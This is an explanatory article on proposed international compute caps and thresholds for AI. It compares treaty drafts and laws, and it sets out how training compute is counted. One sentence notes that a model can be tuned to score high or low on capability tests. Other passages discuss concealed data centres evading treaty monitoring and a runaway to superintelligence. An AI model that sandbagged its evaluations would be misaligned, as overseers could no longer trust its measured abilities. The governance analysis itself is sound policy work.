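# International standards for training and running AI systems below a compute cap

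## Compute, caps, thresholds and standards

A compute cap is a proposed legal limit on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Several proposals for governing advanced AI internationally pair the cap with a lower limit, called a threshold. AI systems between the two limits fall in the regulated range, where developers may proceed only if they meet safety standards. No such international regime exists. The European Union has a threshold in force but no cap, and the United States had a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order that set it in 2025. The proposals cover the cap and its enforcement in some detail but include very little on what a developer below the cap would have to do.

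### Training, running and the two units

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, scores its answers and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The long first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Shorter rounds of post-training then refine the model. In inference, a computer runs a user's request through the finished weights to produce an answer, such as a travel itinerary.

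Training and running AI systems both use compute, which here means the amount of calculation. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed.

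The leading models of early 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. Matching that would take everyone on Earth around a billion years at one calculation per person every five seconds, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Total compute describes a training run well because the run ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and for a popular one it can eventually use far more compute than training did. A limit on running AI is therefore easier to state as a rate of computation, as Aguirre does.

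### Why regulators count compute

Nobody can know in advance which models could cause large-scale harm, so regulators use compute as a substitute. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Developers of large models budget their chips well ahead, and they can work out the approximate total from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, by which time the developer has spent the money and a thief could already steal the weights.

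Outsiders can also check a developer's declared compute total. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so an inspector could compare the total with billing records without seeing the model's weights or training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that capability tests are harder to check. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and a developer can tune a model to score high or low. Two red teams (groups that attack a model to find its flaws) can reach different conclusions, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

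Counting compute is useful to a regulator only because compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have observed in training. As compute rises, along with data and model size, a model's loss (its error in predicting material it has not seen) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and its ability at practical tasks generally improves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. Training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier, but about a third across all 809 models. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the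 10th.

In a regime with two limits, a cap set near the frontier applies where compute correlates strongly with capability, but the threshold has to sort models trained with less compute. Among those, a small model from one laboratory may well outperform a larger one from another.

Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, in 2024 prices, so a threshold in that range exempts university groups and most start-ups. Only a few companies can attempt frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A fixed threshold exempts fewer developers as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

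### A proxy for a proxy

Aguirre, who favours compute limits, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler add loss to this chain. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that all three correlations are loose. Arithmetic ability was near zero in the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but a regulator often needs to know whether a model gets the answer fully right.

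The link from capability to risk is even looser, because harm depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well the targets can defend themselves. Small specialised models can be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A compute threshold low enough to cover such programs would hardly be practical.

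Inference is the fastest-growing weakness of training-compute thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, as "reasoning" systems work through a problem in many intermediate steps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained below a threshold might then perform like one above it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts and reasons at length. This substitution has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Still, Ansari found that the EU, US and UK instruments built around training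 compute all ignored inference.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and they recommended leaving it out of the count. A year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission co-written by Heim, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its R1 model into post-training. They concluded that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, but still rated compute the best proxy available before deployment.

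*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler reply that this misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which in their scheme is an initial filter. A developer that crosses it must notify the regulator and run tests, and the results then decide which precautions the regulator should require. If a harmless model is caught by mistake, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. They conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

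### Prohibiting and managing

A cap fits poorly with that rule because it uses a crude measure to impose a ban that no audit or test result can lift. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may continue to sell it.

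Aguirre defends the bluntness of a compute cap because it makes enforcement easier. He argues that a prohibition needs practical verification and definitions that are as crisp as possible, because rival states need assurance that the others are not cheating. The powerful general AI that society means to keep, by contrast, has many gray areas and takes strong institutions to manage. This is a good argument for limiting something inspectors can measure, such as compute. It does not show that AI becomes dangerous at any particular amount of compute, and a cap set in the wrong place would either forbid useful systems or let dangerous ones through.

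The case for a cap also depends on the claim that nobody can currently show the systems above it to be safe. Aguirre holds that people could not control an AI far more capable than themselves. If that is right, no developer could honestly meet a standard for such a system, and a flat prohibition would be simpler. Anyone who thinks adequate tests are within reach will see less need for a cap and will want the standards to apply above it as well. Below the cap, developers are presumed free to build, and standards are needed to separate sound systems from unsound ones, which a FLOP count cannot do.

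### Where the two-limit idea comes from

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture drafted a treaty that already paired a compute cap with standards for systems below it. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), states would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI above a "Moratorium Threshold", in effect a cap. Between that and a lower "Danger Threshold", anyone developing or using a system would have to show that they are following "appropriate regulations and safeguards". The draft's examples include information security, probabilistic risk assessment and third-party audits. It describes both thresholds as "imperfect proxies". But each state would regulate separately, and the draft sets no common test of what is appropriate, so the same system might pass in one country and fail in another.

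Aguirre's March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, goes a step further, but only in one sentence of its appendixes. They sketch how a compute cap might come about, starting with a pause in the United States and ending with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the last stage, while the agency's limits take legal force, international standards "may be developed" for training and running AI above a threshold but below the limit. The sentence does not specify who would write the standards or what they would require. The essay also has a table of safety tiers, but it assigns approval to national authorities, and only the top, prohibited tier depends on a compute figure.

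### Standards and laws

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how to measure, build, manage or test something, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether a company has complied. For example, a law might forbid anyone to train a model above 10^25 FLOP without adequate safeguards, and a standard would specify how to count the FLOP and what makes a safeguard adequate. A standard binds a developer only once a law, treaty or contract requires compliance with it, so Aguirre lists standards as soft law and regulations as hard law.

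A compute limit has no definite meaning without a standard for measuring compute. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Aguirre prefers to count 16-bit operations, and warns that a chip's speed can vary roughly tenfold with arithmetic precision and hardware design. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, while the preamble to the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The same model could therefore be over or under a limit depending on the counting method. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. Aguirre wants standards organisations to write one, first the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and then international bodies.

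A process standard sets out what the developer must do, such as commission an independent audit or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A performance standard sets out what the system must achieve, such as a risk of major harm below an agreed level or a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre's tiers include both. An inspector can easily confirm that an audit took place, but a developer might pass the audit with a dangerous model. A performance standard would rule out such a model, provided someone can quantify the risk and also justify the estimate, which Aguirre asks of any guarantee.

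## Where the proposals set the threshold and the cap

Four proposals for an international regime give figures for both a threshold and a cap on training compute. Two would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the other two would not regulate training below 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with compute between those figures would be illegal under the first two and unregulated under the others. Because the two pairs' regulated ranges do not overlap, safety standards written for one range would not apply to any model in the other.

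Miotti's 2023 draft treaty sets a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and a cap of 10^24. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) keep the same cap but raise the threshold to 10^22 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a threshold of 10^25 and a cap of 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten's enforcement study, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), lists the same threshold and cap for *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors first published in 2024.

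| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Chip rental at the threshold | Chip rental at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | $700 | $700,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | $7,000 | $700,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | $7 million | $700 million |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | $7 million | $700 million |

The costs are scaled in proportion from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. They roughly indicate who would have to meet the standards. An audit costing, say, $100,000 would hardly matter to a company spending $700 million on a training run, but it would cost about 14 times as much as a $7,000 run. Standards for the lower range would therefore have to be very cheap to follow, or few small developers would train anything above the threshold.

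The thresholds also trigger different requirements. Miotti's draft would require developers to show that they follow suitable safeguards, while Scher and colleagues would have them obtain approval and accept monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the lower limits in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre as licensing thresholds, but Aguirre's own text is less clear. Developers would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the sentence about international standards doesn't specify where those standards begin. Aguirre would also exempt models at least ten times below the cap from strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of fault), which sets another threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

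Other proposals have only one of the two limits, or more than two. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several of them. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A companion paper to Miotti's treaty similarly reserves training above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and no lower threshold. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their limits as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of using FLOP, so someone else would have to work out which models exceed them.

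### The argument for a low cap

Scher and colleagues defend their low limits by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limits too high could be disastrous. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains the reasoning in more detail. The limits are meant to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe.

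MIRI gives two reasons why scaling laws cannot be used to calculate how much compute is dangerous. First, the laws predict only a model's loss, so a forecaster would have to link loss to benchmark scores and then show that the benchmark reflects real work, which is notoriously difficult. Second, the laws assume that training methods and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

MIRI accepts that any figure is a gamble. The cap of 10^24 is a bet that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute using the methods and data available when the agreement starts, and the threshold of 10^22 is a bet that nobody could do it with even less compute after some illegal research. To improve the odds, the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would probably check runs between the threshold and the cap against a list of permitted algorithms, all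 of which predate the agreement.

Another reason for choosing a low figure is the delay before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI expects to be a year or two. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. MIRI suspects that the recent trend is much faster. It also thinks that the frontier models of 2025 may already have been close to dangerous, since AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI argues for caution because it is unclear how close the danger is, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff.

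This is a good argument for caution, but if nobody knows where the danger begins, it supports a cap of 10^23, or a ban on all new training, as well as it supports 10^24. MIRI says that it is not attached to its figures, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes many of its numerical limits as a best guess. MIRI seems to have chosen the cap with existing models in mind. It is a little below the compute used to train several near-frontier models of 2025, so new models would probably start out less capable than the best ones already available. MIRI regards that gap as a safety margin and would accept better models if it knew that they were safe.

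MIRI set the threshold at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing would not cross it by accident.

### The argument for a high cap

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 exceeded the compute of every AI system that existed in March 2025, so it would have left them all legal and given developers some room to build larger ones. He allows that a higher or lower cap might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute.

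Aguirre's cap can be higher than MIRI's partly because it has a narrower aim, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he also considers dangerous, unless the limit is quite low. He therefore relies on liability and licensing to prevent it. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and the most capable systems would need the strongest evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues do not share his confidence in rules below the cap. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

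The right height for the cap depends on whether regulators can write standards that reliably stop dangerous systems below it. If they can, a high cap allows many useful models at little extra risk. If they cannot, Aguirre's regime would permit models with up to a thousand times as much training compute as MIRI's would, with no dependable way to tell which are safe.

Aguirre's proposed cap has risen over time. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an earlier version of the same essay, Aguirre (2023) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 10^25 FLOP and suggested that this might mark the boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. That version left the cap unspecified. A later revision set it at 10^26 FLOP, and the 2025 version raised it to 10^27. Miotti's cap rose more, from 10^24 in the 2023 treaty to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*.

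Training methods improved over the same period, which should have reduced the compute needed to build something dangerous. Caps based on danger should therefore have fallen, but the proposed caps rose as the largest models grew, perhaps because governments are more likely to accept a cap that does not require companies to withdraw their products. That is a reasonable political consideration, but it does not show whether a model just under the cap would be safe.

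*A Narrow Path* says that its first set of measures, if governments carry them out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A fixed cap of 10^27 could hardly achieve this alone. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after ten years a given amount of compute would achieve what takes about 59,000 times as much today. The plan would therefore have to rely on its other measures, or on lowering the cap.

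### Hidden data centres

A low cap is harder to enforce than a high one, because a violation takes fewer chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest sites need conspicuous cooling towers or chiller plants, while a site with 1,000 chips can use cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it.

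MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. At the same speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape detection, could break MIRI's cap in about 28 hours but would need over three years to break Aguirre's. These rough figures ignore other ways of finding a hidden site, such as whistleblowers and sales records, and assume that nobody is deliberately disguising the site. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

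In MIRI's post, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that higher limits would be more practical to monitor, but they give this little weight. They would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, though they admit that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters that small.

Ease of enforcement is a weak reason to prefer a high cap if dangerous systems need much less compute. A treaty that reliably stopped runs of 10^27 FLOP would be of little use if someone could build superintelligence with 10^25. The difficulty of finding small clusters matters more because it limits what any cap can achieve. If a few hundred chips were enough to build a dangerous system, lowering the cap to that level would make the system illegal, but inspectors would still have little chance of stopping it.

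### A power to pause instead of a cap

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, so the proposal doesn't have to specify a cap. Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and call their proposal a conditional treaty.

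This design accounts for the weak link between compute and danger. Regulators could allow a very large but harmless model and stop a smaller one that failed its audits. But the treaty would depend heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They also quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

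The effect of a conditional treaty would then depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He wants tests that would clearly convince them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil think that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If the tests were inconclusive, development would continue under Righetti's assumption but stop under Miotti and Wasil's standard. Under their standard, the treaty would work much like a cap for any model that nobody knew how to test.

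The United States used something like a power to pause in June 2026, although over the release of models and not their training. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes how the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 while the government approved access customer by customer. Similar worries about cyberattacks had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. Hashim thought it good that the government was acting at all, but pointed out that it had no defined standards for when a model is safe to release. A treaty with a power to pause and no agreed standards could leave developers in the same position, and governments might also suspect each other of pausing foreign companies for commercial reasons.

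### Laws with a threshold and no cap

Existing laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and none bans a model for its size. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Provos's *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have applied from the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

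The tenfold difference between the European and American figures greatly affects how many companies the laws cover. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few US companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral was among the many, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

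Legislators have reason to like a single numerical threshold, even a crude one. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on the law firm Cravath's website, argues that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, although it also urges care in choosing what to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) used 10^26 FLOP as the trigger for a tier of systems with the potential for major harm, before the EU and the US states settled on their figures. Aguirre's 2025 tiers for systems below the cap depend instead on autonomy, generality and intelligence, which are closer to what makes a system dangerous but much harder to measure.

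Scholefield and colleagues observe that proposed treaties generally have lower thresholds than these laws. The laws are also much milder, mostly requiring developers that cross their thresholds to test, document and report. Miotti's and MIRI's drafts reverse Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter duties should have higher thresholds, since their ban begins at a tenth of the compute at which the EU asks for an evaluation. People who accept MIRI's view of the danger will see that as evidence that the laws are far too lax, while others will wonder why models that the EU considers too small for special scrutiny should be illegal everywhere.

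### Where known models would fall

Actual models make the differences easier to see. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Aguirre cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took a hundred-thousandth as much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25.

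| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Miotti's draft; Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10^20 | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Above cap | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Above cap | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
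| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Above cap | In regulated range | Above threshold | Below threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above cap | In regulated range | Above threshold | Below threshold |

None of the five models falls in the regulated range of Miotti's or MIRI's draft. The version of GPT-3 in which arithmetic ability appeared would, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Standards for that range would apply to models with less training compute than GPT-4, though better methods could make new models considerably more capable than older ones of the same size. Aguirre's standards would have to cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and much larger systems.

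The two drafts with a cap of 10^24 would also treat existing models differently. Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using models above the cap, so everyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, would be breaking the law. The MIRI agreement bans only new training above the cap, so people could continue to use R1, but DeepSeek could not train another model with as much compute.

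It is unclear whether any model has passed 10^27 FLOP. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates exist for only some models. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it launched that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many took considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only most of the models.

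Most of the year's Claude models therefore used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by Aguirre's cap, so the cap would not have prevented Anthropic from training them. They also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be above the EU's threshold. Provos reports that Anthropic has proposed a framework that starts at 10^25 FLOP for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

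The AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). As larger training runs become more feasible, a cap of 10^27 FLOP may start to constrain developers, even if it has not done so yet.

backslashN sees Anthropic's figures as a problem for any agreement that relies on tracking compute, because developers with unmonitored chips may soon be able to build dangerous systems, if they cannot already. MIRI's figures for chip speed support this concern, since they imply that a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. Its operators would still need to match Anthropic's methods and data to get a comparable model.

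## Counting the compute used in training

Two developers could train identical models and honestly declare totals more than ten times apart if only one counted the compute used to train an older model that generated some of the training data. A regime with a threshold and a cap therefore needs a standard for counting compute before it needs any safety standard.

Three documents offer rules for counting training compute. An appendix to Aguirre's essay defines it very broadly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of leading AI companies, defines it narrowly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually fall in between and are the most detailed. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

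### Two ways to calculate a total

One method starts from the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter (another name for a weight). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a simple formula:

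training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for the Llama 3 models. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and the result by six, gives an estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same estimate from the Austrian regulator RTR.

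The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so they average less than their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), would perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 70 days at 40 per cent utilisation. This total is within about 2 per cent of Llama's.

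The Frontier Model Forum considers the design-based method more precise but accepts the hardware-based one, especially for a first estimate. The hardware-based method needs only records of chips and time, not details of the model or its data. Its weakness is that the result depends on the utilisation figure used. If the cluster had run at 30 per cent, the total would be 2.9 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it would be 4.8 × 10^25.

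The design-based formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many models send each token through only part of the network. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, putting the larger number into the formula makes the total ten times too high. In its draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, told developers to use the number of active parameters. The final guidelines offer the formula only for some dense models and otherwise have developers work out the operations in each pass.

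Under either method, a model's training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One of the European Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Only the smaller model passes the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

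The two methods can give different totals when developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so the chips that trained Llama would have performed 5.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out recalculation because it does not make the model more capable, so anyone who starts from hardware records has to subtract it.

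### The compute causal graph

Aguirre's broad definition depends on what he calls a compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, the graph contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes training the model, preparing the data and producing the output itself. If another AI model supplied some of the data, the graph also includes the computations behind that model, and so on back to the point where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". A model's training compute is all the computation in the graph of the finished network. Developers may leave out an earlier computation only if they have a clear reason to believe it had no effect.

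For a single network trained on material that people created, this method gives the same total as the usual ones. The totals differ when models learn from other models, and the difference can build up over generations. If each new model uses three times as much compute as the last and learns from its predecessor's outputs, counting all its ancestors adds at most half to the newest model's own total. But a cap would stop compute per model from growing this way. If a company trained a series of models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, every one learning from the one before, the fifth would reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, although each training run used only a fifth of that amount.

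That may be what Aguirre wants, since he is trying to prevent a runaway in which AI systems build ever better successors. It would also make the cap tighter over time without anyone deciding to lower it. How much tighter depends on what counts as a significant human change, which the appendix gives no test for.

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but a list of exemptions narrows this considerably. The definition also depends on the threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, developers count the cumulative total, including some of the compute used to prepare data, while for the lower 10^23 threshold they count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. This makes the calculation easier for small developers, but a figure for one threshold is not always comparable with a figure for the other.

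### Fine-tuning and reward models

Aguirre adds to the original model's total the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. The European Commission also includes fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum has no separate rule for fine-tuning, but recommends that a developer with several variants of the same base model report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

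Heim and Koessler's advice to leave fine-tuning out matters more as post-training grows. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a fifth as much post-training uses 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP in total, just over the EU threshold, but would stay below it if only pre-training counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

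An operation spent on reasoning training can improve a model more than one spent on pre-training, but adding the two together counts them equally. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o extra reasoning training and letting it use more computation when answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, probably with less than a tenth more training compute. Epoch AI believes that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. A standard could give reasoning training a higher weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be and it would probably change with each new method, whereas a plain sum gives everyone the same answer.

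Reasoning training often needs a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers. Aguirre's graph would include the compute used to train the reward model, because different scores would have produced a different main model. The European Commission exempts this compute. The Frontier Model Forum does not mention reward models, but it would usually leave them out because it counts components as one model only if the developer has trained them together. Epoch AI regards leaving out this compute as a substantial omission, since a company may generate millions of responses to build a good reward model.

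### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. Generating it takes only forward passes, which use about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters would use about 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case.

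The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including rejected samples, unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. If a 500-billion-parameter model had to generate ten trillion tokens to yield one trillion good ones, generation alone would take 10^25 FLOP, as much as the EU threshold.

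The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This is sensible, but it means that 10^24 FLOP used to generate a synthetic dataset counts toward a model's total only if the dataset is private.

Aguirre would count the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train the model that generated it. Since GPT-4o produced training material for phi-4, phi-4's total would include all the compute used to train GPT-4o. The rule is very hard to apply to text from the web, some of which AI models have written, because a developer can rarely trace which model wrote a page or how much a person edited it afterwards. Applied strictly, the rule could add compute from several large older models to the total for almost every new language model.

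The Frontier Model Forum has no rule for synthetic data, and the Commission's rule may need extending because models now do more than write samples. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company Moonshot, which used models to create whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter human-written data and add reasoning steps to it. The Commission's general rule seems to cover this work because the work improves the model, but its specific instructions deal only with generating data.

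### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. These outputs may be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth.

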